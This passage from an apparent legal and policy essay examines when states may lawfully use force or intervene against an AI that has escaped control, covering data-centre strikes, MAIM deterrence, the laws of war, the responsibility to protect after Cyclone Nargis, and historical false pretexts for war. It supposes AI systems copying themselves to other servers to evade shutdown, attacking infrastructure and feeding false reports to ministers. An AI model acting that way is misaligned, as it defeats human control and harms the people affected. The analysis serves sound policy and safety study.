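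A state intervening against an AI that its host had lost control of would find it much harder to show that an attack was coming. Schmitt could quote Khamenei as evidence of Iran's intent, but an AI's statements about its aims may not predict what it does, and the host government would have threatened nobody. Schmitt's argument that those who make threats should bear the risk of being misread therefore gives no reason to place that risk on the host state's population.

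The affected state would have to rely on the AI's behaviour instead. The best evidence would be malicious code already inside a power station's controls, preferably with a record that the same code had damaged a smaller target. If engineers found a command set to run in three hours and could neither remove it nor disconnect the station, a strike that would stop the command from running might meet even the timing requirement in Webster's formula, though the other doubts about self-defence against software would remain.

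Without such evidence, only two conditions of Schmitt's test remain, a dangerous capability and a closing window. Any data centre running an advanced model could meet both, because the model might one day escape and copy itself. The Center for International Policy similarly objects to the case for bombing Iran, arguing that if a state may attack because of capabilities it expects another to develop, the argument has no natural limit. The danger of abuse is greater with AI, since many more countries have data centres than enrichment plants.

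The window may also be too short for an air strike to work. Israel feared that Iran would move a finished weapon underground. The equivalent for AI is a copy on another server, which might exist within minutes. OpenAI took several days to learn that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign government would probably learn later still, and by the time its aircraft were ready, it might be bombing a building that the AI no longer depended on. The developer and the host have the best chance of acting in time.

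The attacks on Iran also show that an attack can leave the attacker knowing less about the danger. Bombing a data centre could destroy the logs that investigators would need to find out whether any copies of the AI had left. It could also kill the engineers who understood the system, and the host state might refuse to share more information while it feared another raid. If the affected state has time to send investigators first, it probably does not face an imminent attack.

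The warning from Osirak applies less strongly to AI in one respect. Saddam Hussein wanted the reactor Israel had destroyed and set out to replace it, while a government that had truly lost control of an AI would have no reason to rebuild that system. But it might well move its other AI projects to hidden sites, and so might other governments that saw the attack. Foreign states would then find the next loss of control harder to detect.

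A government that fears what a foreign AI may do next year has no right of self-defence yet. It can take its evidence to the Security Council, which may act on a threat to the peace long before an attack is imminent.

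## Data centres as targets: proposals, practice and the laws of war

Several writers have argued that governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb data centres abroad, and in 2026 armed forces began attacking data centres. Neither the proposals nor the attacks concerned an AI that had already escaped control, so neither applies directly to an intervention against one.

### Who has proposed strikes, and why

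In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Yudkowsky, an American researcher, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. He wanted governments to enforce the ban even on countries that had not agreed to it, and to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". By "rogue" he meant a data centre that broke the ban, not one whose owners had lost control. He was willing to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce it. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so such a ban could not by itself make it lawful to bomb a state that had not joined.

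Two years later, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking and in the extreme case by striking data centres. They said this described the great powers' existing situation, though they also recommended ways to make it more stable.

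Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that those rivals could not rely on its promises. In the paper's account, the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Other states would want to stop this and could, because the data centres needed for frontier development are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to race for superintelligence.

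Jacob Stokes's proposal is more cautious, in that it recommends studying intervention. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, he suggests that American officials run an exercise to work out when and how they might keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. He also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. His analysis weakens the case for MAIM, because he argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might sometimes fail.

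All these writers want to stop somebody from building a system. Other states can threaten or bargain with the government responsible, and if they sabotage its project, a delay of several months counts as success. When an AI is already out of control, a delay helps only if someone uses the time to shut it down. The host state may also be friendly and want the system shut down. Hendrycks and Khoja connect the two problems because they expect a recursion to raise the risk that nobody controls the resulting AI, which would alarm even a state's allies. But sabotage at that stage would still be preventive, so the right of self-defence would not cover it.

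### The dispute over MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja summarise and answer several criticisms of MAIM. Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot see each other's AI progress clearly and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues fear that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks. They also doubt that the threat would deter, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so rivals who treated it as their red line would notice too late.

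Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and the risk of escalation come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose to reduce both through graduated sabotage, talks about red lines, and inspections of data centres. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think red lines can be inexact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

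The answer on red lines is reasonable for governments that talk to each other, but the answer on visibility is weaker, because a policy of early sabotage makes every misreading more dangerous. CNAS allows that the arrival of AGI may not be a discrete or observable event. The talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, whose production requires enrichment plants and leaves radiological traces. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes. A deterrence system that depends on inspections could likewise lose access to them after its first use.

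Once an AI has escaped human control, its victims may see its attacks in their own networks but not know where it is running.

### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to the digital rights group SMEX, and Amazon expected full repairs to take months. SMEX also cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran. The intent behind at least one strike was unclear, as Just Security could not tell whether it had narrowly missed a data centre or damaged it while aimed at something else.

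In October, Ukraine attacked three of the six large data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian internet and cloud company, within four days. On the night of 7 October, drones started a fire at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that put the site out of operation. The site reportedly held two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). A strike on 9 October disabled several modules of a second site, in Kaluga, and another that weekend completely shut down a third site, in Vladimir. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, and Yandex said no employees were injured at Kaluga.

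The effects on civilians spread much further than the fires. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto and Oxford universities, lists taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors among the services affected. The group's data suggest that organisations in Belarus, Moldova and Central Asia also use Yandex for email and for the system that directs users to websites. Repairs will take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

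The software was harder to destroy than the buildings. On the day of the first strike, Yandex said it had finished moving workloads from Sasovo to its other sites (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Connectivity to its network had nonetheless fallen to about 70 per cent of normal. If a runaway AI had been running at Sasovo, the company's own recovery procedures might have moved it safely to another site. Ukraine had taken a similar precaution on a national scale in 2022, when it moved critical government and banking systems abroad.

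None of these attacks is a precedent for using force against an AI. They took place in wars already under way, and no attacker claimed to be stopping a system that had escaped control.

### What even a lawful intervener may not attack

A state that has the Security Council's authorisation, or a good claim of self-defence, must still obey the laws of war once an armed conflict exists. These laws bind both sides, whichever is in the right. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks. An intervener, too, would first have to determine whether the data centre is a military objective.

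Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, an object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this definition as customary law in every kind of armed conflict.

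Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* separates a data centre's building and support systems from its servers and network equipment, and both from its data and applications, and rejects treating the whole as a single object. Some of the servers might be a military objective because they run an army's targeting software, while the cooling plant serves mostly civilian customers. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) accepts that commercial data centres supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

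Each site also needs its own assessment. In July, Ukrainian drones hit warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, and President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for Russian drones. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* stresses Schmitt's rule that a finding about one facility does not settle the status of another, even if the same company owns both. By the same rule, a developer's loss of control at one data centre would not make its other sites targets. Kyiv describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites, but the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so the legality of the strikes depends on what each site was doing for Russia's armed forces.

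An attack on a valid target must still be proportionate. The laws of war apply this test to each attack, whereas the law of self-defence applies it to the operation as a whole. They forbid an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates. Lawyers generally leave inconvenience out of this calculation, so lost taxi bookings would count for little. But a failed glucose monitor can endanger a life, and planners who know that a data centre supports medical devices have to count that danger even if the patients live hundreds of kilometres away.

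An attacker must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and warning civilians effectively unless circumstances do not permit it. The AI may read the host's messages, so a warning could give it time to copy itself. Leaflets dropped shortly before the strike might still let the night staff leave. These workers remain civilians even if they work inside a military objective.

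The host state also has duties, and it can meet some of them years before any strike. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in a war. If a host state keeps its ambulance service off the servers that run experimental AI, it protects patients from an air strike on those servers and can more easily switch the servers off itself.

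### When the opponent is an AI

The laws of war apply only in an armed conflict, and whether one exists depends more on the host government's consent than on the AI. If a foreign air force bombs a data centre without that consent, most lawyers would say that an international armed conflict has begun, even if the strike was aimed only at the AI, because one state has used force on another's territory.

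If the host state has consented to the operation, there is no armed conflict between the two states. The only other kind of armed conflict requires prolonged violence involving an organised armed group, which lawyers have always understood to consist of people. No court has treated software as a party to a war, although copies of an AI may coordinate better than many militias. If there is no armed conflict, human rights law would govern the operation, and it is stricter about killing. A security guard's death might be lawful incidental harm under the laws of war, but under human rights law the state would normally have to show that using potentially lethal force was absolutely necessary to protect other lives.

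The laws of war do apply to an uninvited intervener, but they may protect the building it wants to destroy. If a private company's AI has seized a civilian data centre that the host's army does not use, the site contributes nothing to the host's military action, so it would appear to be a civilian object. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime. The site would lose this protection if the AI had taken over the host's armed drones and was directing them from there.

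The intervener could answer that Article 52(2) does not specify whose military action counts, and that an AI wrecking a foreign power grid is doing what an enemy force would do. A state that pleads self-defence against the AI could consistently argue this, since it already treats the AI as an attacker. The argument is harder for a state acting on a Security Council resolution that found only a threat to the peace, which the Council can do without identifying an attacker. So the state with Council authorisation may have the weaker case for calling the data centre a military objective, even though its right to use force is stronger. No court has faced this problem, and the Council should address it in any resolution that authorises a strike.

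CCDCOE records disagreement about whether an operation that only manipulates data is an "attack" under the laws of war. If it is not, engineers could delete the AI's files remotely without first showing that the server was a military objective, though they would still need a legal basis for entering the network.

### Whether destroying the building would work

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that frontier development is vulnerable, but their argument concerns the huge sites where companies develop new models. Running a finished model takes far less hardware. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers it learned in training) fills about one terabyte if each weight takes one byte, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in roughly 13 minutes. A single large AI server can then run the copy, and commercial data centres in many countries rent out such servers.

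If working copies of the AI exist elsewhere and can continue the attack, bombing one data centre fails several legal tests. Force that does not protect the victim is not necessary for self-defence. Article 42 of the UN Charter likewise provides for such action "as may be necessary" to maintain or restore peace. Under the laws of war, an attack that changes nothing offers no definite military advantage.

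A strike can be useful even if some copies of the AI survive. An AI that lost its largest site might have too few computers left to attack hundreds of hospitals at once, which could give engineers time to repair the weakness it was exploiting. The attacking state should therefore compare the harm it expects from the surviving copies with the harm it expects if it does not strike, giving less weight to a copy in storage than to one that is running and still has stolen passwords.

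The attacker would have to support that comparison with evidence, such as network records showing how much data had left the site and where it went. Missing records would not prove that no copy existed. If the AI had been connected to the internet for days, the attacker could reasonably assume that it had escaped to another server, and a plan that depended on destroying one building would need unusually good evidence that it had not.

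The case for a strike would be strongest at the end of a joint shutdown. Suppose cloud companies and governments in a dozen countries had found and disabled every other running copy of the AI, and one host government refused to cut the power to the last. Destroying that site might then stop the harm. But the refusing government would be isolated, and the other states could first try cutting its data centre off from foreign networks.

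## The responsibility to protect and its limits after Cyclone Nargis

If a runaway AI kills people only in the host state, no other state can claim self-defence. Governments that wanted to act for the victims' sake would probably invoke the responsibility to protect (R2P), the UN's 2005 commitment to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Cyclone Nargis, which struck Myanmar in 2008, raised the question of whether R2P also applies when a government turns away foreign help while its people die in a disaster.

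### How the idea narrowed between 2001 and 2005

After the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked how the world should respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. To answer him, Canada set up the twelve-member International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, led by Gareth Evans of Australia and Mohamed Sahnoun of Algeria. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), argued that a state has a duty to protect its own people, and that other states must take over that duty if the state is "unwilling or unable" to fulfil it.

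The commission set strict conditions for military intervention. Intervention had to be a last resort, use the minimum force, aim mainly to end human suffering and have a reasonable chance of success. States also had to ask for the Security Council's authorisation first. But the commission broadly defined the harm that could justify intervention. This harm included "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" in which many people were dying or at risk and the state could not or would not cope or call for help. The commission saw no basic moral difference between harm caused by a state and harm caused by others, and it would have allowed force before large-scale killing began if the evidence was clear. An AI that shut down a country's water supply would easily fit this definition of harm without anyone having to prove a crime.

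Governments accepted much less at the UN's World Summit in 2005. Paragraphs 138 and 139 of its outcome document, *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, cover only the four crimes. They provide for collective action only through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its population. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk, 2015) notes that governments deliberately left out natural disasters. They also left the law on force unchanged, so R2P gives no state a new right to use force.

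### The cyclone and the closed border

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar's Irrawaddy delta on 2 and 3 May 2008. Junk puts the death toll at about 140,000, while *The responsibility to protect the survivors of natural disaster* (Barber, 2009) gives an estimate of 130,000 dead or missing and 2.4 million affected.

The ruling generals had crushed protests led by Buddhist monks the year before, and they were about to hold a referendum on a new constitution. Three days after the cyclone they asked for international help, but they refused visas to foreign relief staff, seized two air deliveries from the World Food Programme and deported a Qatari search-and-rescue team. They held the referendum on 10 May and reported 92 per cent support. By 16 May UN agencies had reached only about 100,000 people, according to the Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Cyclone Nargis and the Responsibility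 to Protect* (2008). One report from the delta suggested that officers were keeping high-energy biscuits sent from abroad and handing out ordinary local ones.

On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, who had helped found Doctors Without Borders, proposed invoking R2P through a Security Council resolution that would authorise the delivery of aid and impose it on Myanmar's government. France's UN ambassador said that France "could send men", and a French naval ship was heading for the coast. But President Nicolas Sarkozy did not publicly support the idea, and France ended up asking the Council only for a briefing from John Holmes, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, and a statement calling on Myanmar to let aid workers in. The Council agreed to the briefing but rejected the statement.

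China replied that R2P did not apply to natural disasters and that the cyclone was no threat to international peace. Its representative compared Myanmar's response with France's own handling of the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people. Russia and South Africa considered the disaster a regional matter. Indonesia, then on the Council, generally supported R2P but thought there were better forums for discussing aid. Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) took a similar view.

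UN officials also criticized Kouchner's proposal. Holmes called it unnecessarily confrontational, and Edward Luck, the Secretary-General's special adviser on R2P, called it a "misapplication" of the principle. Britain's UN ambassador agreed with China about the scope of R2P, but the foreign secretary, David Miliband, said every UN instrument should be available.

Myanmar eventually agreed to let ASEAN coordinate foreign aid when the association's foreign ministers met in Singapore on 19 May. The head of the junta had not answered calls from UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, who then flew to Myanmar and on 23 May obtained a promise to admit more aid. America (2008) reported that relief agencies and Western governments doubted the generals would keep it. Officials from Myanmar, ASEAN and the UN formed a joint group to sort out visas and coordinate relief, and more foreign workers began to reach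 the delta. The generals never let the American warships waiting offshore land their supplies, and the ships left in early June.

### Whether the threat helped

Critics of Kouchner say he made matters worse. Thomas Matussek, then Germany's UN ambassador, told Junk that the French rhetoric "delayed the delivery of humanitarian aid by several weeks". The Asia-Pacific Centre argued that the proposal hardened the positions of China, Indonesia and Vietnam, and damaged support for R2P in Asia. The proposal may also have confirmed the generals' suspicion that foreign relief was a cover for overthrowing them.

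The opposite view is that the threat worked because it made ASEAN's offer look safe. Junk cites the political scientist Jürgen Haacke, who thought that invoking R2P put pressure on the junta and was crucial in persuading ASEAN to act as a go-between. During the crisis, Brookings' *The United Nations Can Save Burma* recommended using R2P to increase pressure, not as a prelude to immediate force.

The order of events fits both accounts. ASEAN's ministers met twelve days after Kouchner spoke, but in that time the scale of the disaster also became clearer and China began to criticise Myanmar in public. Only evidence of what the generals discussed among themselves could show which of these moved them. Junk finds that most diplomats sided with the critics. Kouchner later withdrew his call on the grounds that it was inappropriate where there was no conflict, according to E-International Relations'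 *Burma and the responsibility to protect*.

### When refusing aid could be a crime

Kouchner had a better argument, which did not require R2P to cover cyclones. Brookings' *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect* explains that he thought deliberately denying access to the victims caused so much suffering and death that it could be a crime against humanity, one of the four crimes R2P covers. Evans wrote in the Guardian that there was "at least a prima facie case" for this. He was not trying to widen the principle, and in a speech published by the Crisis Group, the conflict-prevention organisation he led, he urged great care about even suggesting that R2P might cover environmental emergencies.

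The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, gives this argument some support. Its list of crimes against humanity includes extermination, which can mean depriving people of food and medicine to destroy part of a population, and "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering. But such acts count only if they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and the perpetrator knows of the attack. The attack need not be military.

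The Asia-Pacific Centre called the argument "tenuous" two weeks after the cyclone. The junta was letting in some aid, agencies already in the country were still working, and the Centre saw no evidence of widespread intent to cause great suffering. The detailed rules that states adopted for the Court also make the argument difficult to prove. A government can carry out a policy of attacking civilians through deliberate inaction only in exceptional circumstances, and judges may not infer such a policy from inaction alone. A prosecutor would therefore need other evidence, such as an order to turn back food convoys or a pattern of starving one ethnic group while feeding its neighbours.

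### From Ban's report to Libya

Ban rejected the wider reading of R2P in 2009. In the United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, he wrote that it applies only to the four crimes "until Member States decide otherwise". He thought extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would undermine the 2005 agreement and make the concept useless in practice. He also confirmed that R2P does not change states' duty not to use force except as the Charter allows. Most of his report concerned a state's duty to protect its own population and the help that others should give it, with collective action reserved for cases where a state manifestly fails in that duty.

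In *The responsibility to protect* (2009), the UN General Assembly only took note of Ban's report and promised further discussion. Governments continued to cite Myanmar as a warning. According to Junk, fears were raised in a 2010 International Law Commission debate that powerful states would abuse a right to intervene in disasters "for their own purposes". Russia had already used the language of R2P over Georgia in August 2008.

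The intervention in Libya then reduced support for using force even in the cases R2P was meant for. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and an armed revolt followed. On 17 March, with his troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. It was the first time the Council had authorised force against a functioning government, without its consent, to protect that government's own people.

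Western aircraft halted Gaddafi's advance on Benghazi. A NATO campaign then continued for seven months while the rebels overthrew the government, and in October the rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, joined Russia and China in accusing NATO of turning a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change. Supporters replied that civilians would not have been safe while Gaddafi's forces could still attack them. A committee of Britain's House of Commons concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change.

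In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution on Syria that did not even authorise force, and Russia's ambassador said the case could not be separated from what had happened in Libya. Brazil proposed that states which use force to protect people should accept stricter limits and closer monitoring. At a 2012 debate, the General Assembly's president stressed that force must be a last resort (United Nations, *World Not Fulfilling 'Never Again' Vow, Secretary-General Tells General Assembly Meeting*, 2012). The Council has not since authorised force against a functioning government to protect that country's people.

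R2P remains in use as a statement of what governments owe their populations. *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2025) lists 45 entries up to December 2025. The latest recalls North Korea's responsibility to protect its people from crimes against humanity. Such language puts pressure on a government, but it is little evidence of whether other states would vote for military action.

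### A separate law for disasters

After Nargis, lawyers developed rules on disasters separately from R2P. The main text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016). It defines a disaster as a calamitous event, or a series of them, that causes widespread death, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage, and so seriously disrupts "the functioning of society". The cause may be natural or human. An AI that cut off a region's water and power for weeks would probably qualify, but the Medicare breach would not. A banking collapse might not qualify either, because the Commission meant to exclude economic and political crises.

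In the draft articles, the "affected State" is the country where the disaster takes place, which in an AI crisis would usually be the host state. The affected state has the main role in directing relief and must seek outside help if the disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity. Other states may offer help, but they need the host's consent to provide it. Under draft article 13, the host must not withhold that consent arbitrarily and must, whenever possible, announce its decision on an offer.

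Under the Commission's commentary, a state may refuse an offer of aid if it is able and willing to respond adequately by itself, if it has accepted enough help from elsewhere, or if the offer does not meet the standards in the articles, which require relief to be neutral and impartial. If none of these applies and no other help is available, a refusal is probably arbitrary. Under these rules, Myanmar could have chosen ASEAN's help over the French navy's, but it could hardly have justified turning away almost everyone while people lacked food.

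An arbitrary refusal does not count as consent. If foreign troops delivered food or engineers anyway, they would violate the host's sovereignty, and the articles give them no right to use force. Other governments would have to rely on diplomatic pressure, a complaint to a court with jurisdiction, or a Security Council resolution. Countermeasures would be legally doubtful if the harm stayed inside the host state, because no other state would be directly injured.

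The articles are not yet binding as a treaty, and the Commission says they contain new rules as well as existing law. Lawyers disagreed in 2008 about whether Myanmar had a legal duty to let aid in, so it would be risky to assume that draft article 13 already reflects customary international law. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2027. The United Nations has scheduled the treaty conference for 25 January to 12 February 2027 in Manila, with two more weeks in August if necessary.

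A preparatory committee met in New York from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Syria was taking part in the talks for the first time (Alzuhairi, 2026, *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention*). Dozens of governments have proposed amendments, including China, France, Iran and Britain. The United Nations lists the United States among those that sent theirs after the meeting. The negotiators could therefore still weaken or remove the ban on arbitrary refusal. Even a binding agreement might not make every provision equally strict, because the Assembly's mandate leaves open the legal effect of particular ones.

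### What this means for a runaway AI

In the fourth variant, where the harm stays inside the host state, an AI disaster resembles a cyclone more than a massacre, because no official wanted it to happen. R2P therefore does not apply merely because many people are dying, though it might apply because of what officials do next.

Suppose an AI has cut off water and electricity in a country's northern provinces. If ministers restore power to the capital first because most of the hospitals are there, that is a hard choice but not a crime. If they reject foreign generators to avoid embarrassment, the refusal is probably arbitrary under the draft articles, but it falls outside R2P. If they turn back water tankers bound for provinces that voted for the opposition, knowing that people there are dying of thirst, they may be committing a crime against humanity. R2P would then apply, whether an AI or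 a drought had caused the shortage.

Proving what officials knew would be harder than in Myanmar, where reports from the delta were reaching the outside world. An AI that controlled the government's communications might hide the deaths from ministers or send them false reports that the tankers had arrived. Ministers deceived in this way would not have knowingly abandoned anyone. Foreign governments should therefore deliver their evidence to the host government's ministers in person and on paper before accusing it of a crime, because a minister who still refuses help after reading the evidence can no longer claim ignorance.

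*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* suggests that human extinction by AI would probably qualify as a crime against humanity. This is plausible if people used the AI to kill, or knowingly let it kill, as part of a policy. It is doubtful if the AI acted alone, because the Rome Statute requires the attack to be part of a state's or organisation's policy, and the Court can try only human beings. A runaway AI could kill more people than any of the atrocities that led to R2P without anyone committing one of the four crimes R2P covers.

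R2P adds less in the third variant, where the host denies the problem and harm crosses the border. The 2005 commitment concerns a state's duty to its own population, so it does not cover people who lose electricity in a neighbouring country. Their government would have to rely on the host's duty of due diligence or, in the gravest cases, on a contested claim of self-defence. The draft articles would let the neighbour seek relief for its own disaster, but they would not let it send engineers into the host state. R2P might still matter if the host's denial also left its own people to die.

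Security Council members who want to act need not mention R2P. The Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying a crime, as it did over Somalia in 1992. In June 1994 it authorised a temporary force for Rwanda because the scale of the humanitarian crisis threatened peace in the region. The same reasoning could cover an AI disaster, and avoiding the R2P label might win votes. Matussek told Junk that Germany had learned from Myanmar to avoid the term in some circumstances, because it united the usual sceptics in opposition. Members who remember Libya would also want to know how the operation would end, since a mandate to shut down one AI could grow into control of the ministries that had failed to stop it.

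Myanmar's generals accepted help from ASEAN neighbours who did not want to replace them. A government that feared for its military secrets or its companies' models might likewise accept engineers from a country with no large AI industry, so sending them might be a better first offer. The host would also find it harder to claim security reasons for refusing them. But few such engineers may understand an advanced American or Chinese system, and neither the United States nor China belongs to a regional body that could do what ASEAN did. Agreeing on access to Myanmar also took about three weeks, which would be far too slow if the AI were still spreading.

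## False claims of danger as grounds for war

A host government that turns foreign engineers away may believe that the foreigners have invented the danger. It has some reason to suspect this, because governments have gone to war over attacks that never happened and weapons that did not exist. A pretext is a stated justification for force that conceals the real motive or rests on facts known to be false.

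A government might announce that it must bomb a data centre because a foreign AI has escaped control. It may have forged the evidence, exaggerated a small escape into a threat to the nation, or made an honest mistake. Or the AI may really have escaped, and the government may welcome an excuse to destroy a rival's computers. Other states would hear the same announcement in every case, and in earlier wars the truth often came out only after the fighting had begun.

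### Staged attacks at Mukden and Gleiwitz

On the night of 18 September 1931, an explosion slightly damaged a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. The Japanese army that guarded the line blamed Chinese soldiers, claimed self-defence and had taken the city by the next day, but its own officers had planted the explosive. The army's account was open to doubt even then, because a train reportedly crossed the spot soon after the explosion without derailing.

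China appealed to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, but the League's investigators did not reach Manchuria until April 1932. That autumn they reported that Japan's operations were not legitimate self-defence, though they accepted that officers on the spot might have thought they were. By then Japan had occupied Manchuria and set up a puppet state there. Proof that the officers had staged the blast came only after the Second World War, largely from Japanese participants.

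On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a message in Polish. The deception had to last only a few hours, because Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, described it six years later in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials.

### The attack that did not happen in the Gulf of Tonkin

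North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox on 2 August 1964, an attack the U.S. Naval Institute (2008) considers beyond doubt. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August, and Congress then gave President Lyndon Johnson broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

The second attack never happened. Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), found in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that North Vietnam's navy had spent that night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. Some evidence against the attack was available at once. A US Navy pilot at the scene saw no boats, and within hours the mission's commander radioed that he doubted many aspects of the report. But Johnson's officials also had the NSA's translation of an intercepted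 message, which seemed to confirm the attack. The NSA had combined two separate messages in that translation, which probably described the fighting of 2 August.

Hanyok also found that NSA left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts out of its later reports. He thought its staff wanted to support the Navy's account, but he found no sign that they manufactured evidence. Louis Giles, an NSA official, replied in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that NSA had misled anyone. Giles said it had sent its intercepts to other agencies and flagged its doubt about whether the enemy reported losing two "boats" or two "comrades". On both accounts the claim began as an honest error, but if Hanyok is right, it became an exaggeration once officials stopped passing on the evidence against it.

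The administration also left out part of the background. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the United States had been running covert commando raids on North Vietnam since early 1964, so its ships were sailing off the coast of a country it was already attacking. Hanyok's study first appeared in a classified journal in 2001. Senior NSA officials reportedly resisted its release because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

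### Iraq's missing weapons

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. They had grounds for suspicion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had deceived inspectors after 1991 and still could not account for everything it had made.

But UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, and their findings did not support the governments' certainty. On 7 March, Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) that his teams had found no evidence of the mobile weapons laboratories or underground factories that intelligence agencies had described. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, though Blix said its cooperation had not been immediate. He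 estimated that the remaining work "would not take years, nor weeks, but months."

Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the same meeting that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to the United Nations summary. Infoplease's *Mohamed ElBaradei, 2003 News* recounts that he also exposed documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger as crude forgeries. The Bush administration had used the claim to help justify war, but nobody has shown that American officials forged the papers, and governments can present forged evidence while largely believing their own case.

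That day Britain, the United States and Spain proposed giving Iraq until 17 March to satisfy the Council, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The inspectors left on 18 March. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that on 19 March, the day the war began, he presented his plan for the remaining work.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign of new production. It also concluded that Saddam had meant to resume the work once sanctions ended. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's adviser to the group, told senators in October 2004 that Iraq no longer had a biological stockpile or a nuclear programme either (Kerr, in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). Most American and British officials probably believed that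 Iraq had some weapons, but they exaggerated by presenting old suspicions as established facts.

### Russia's claims about Georgia and Ukraine

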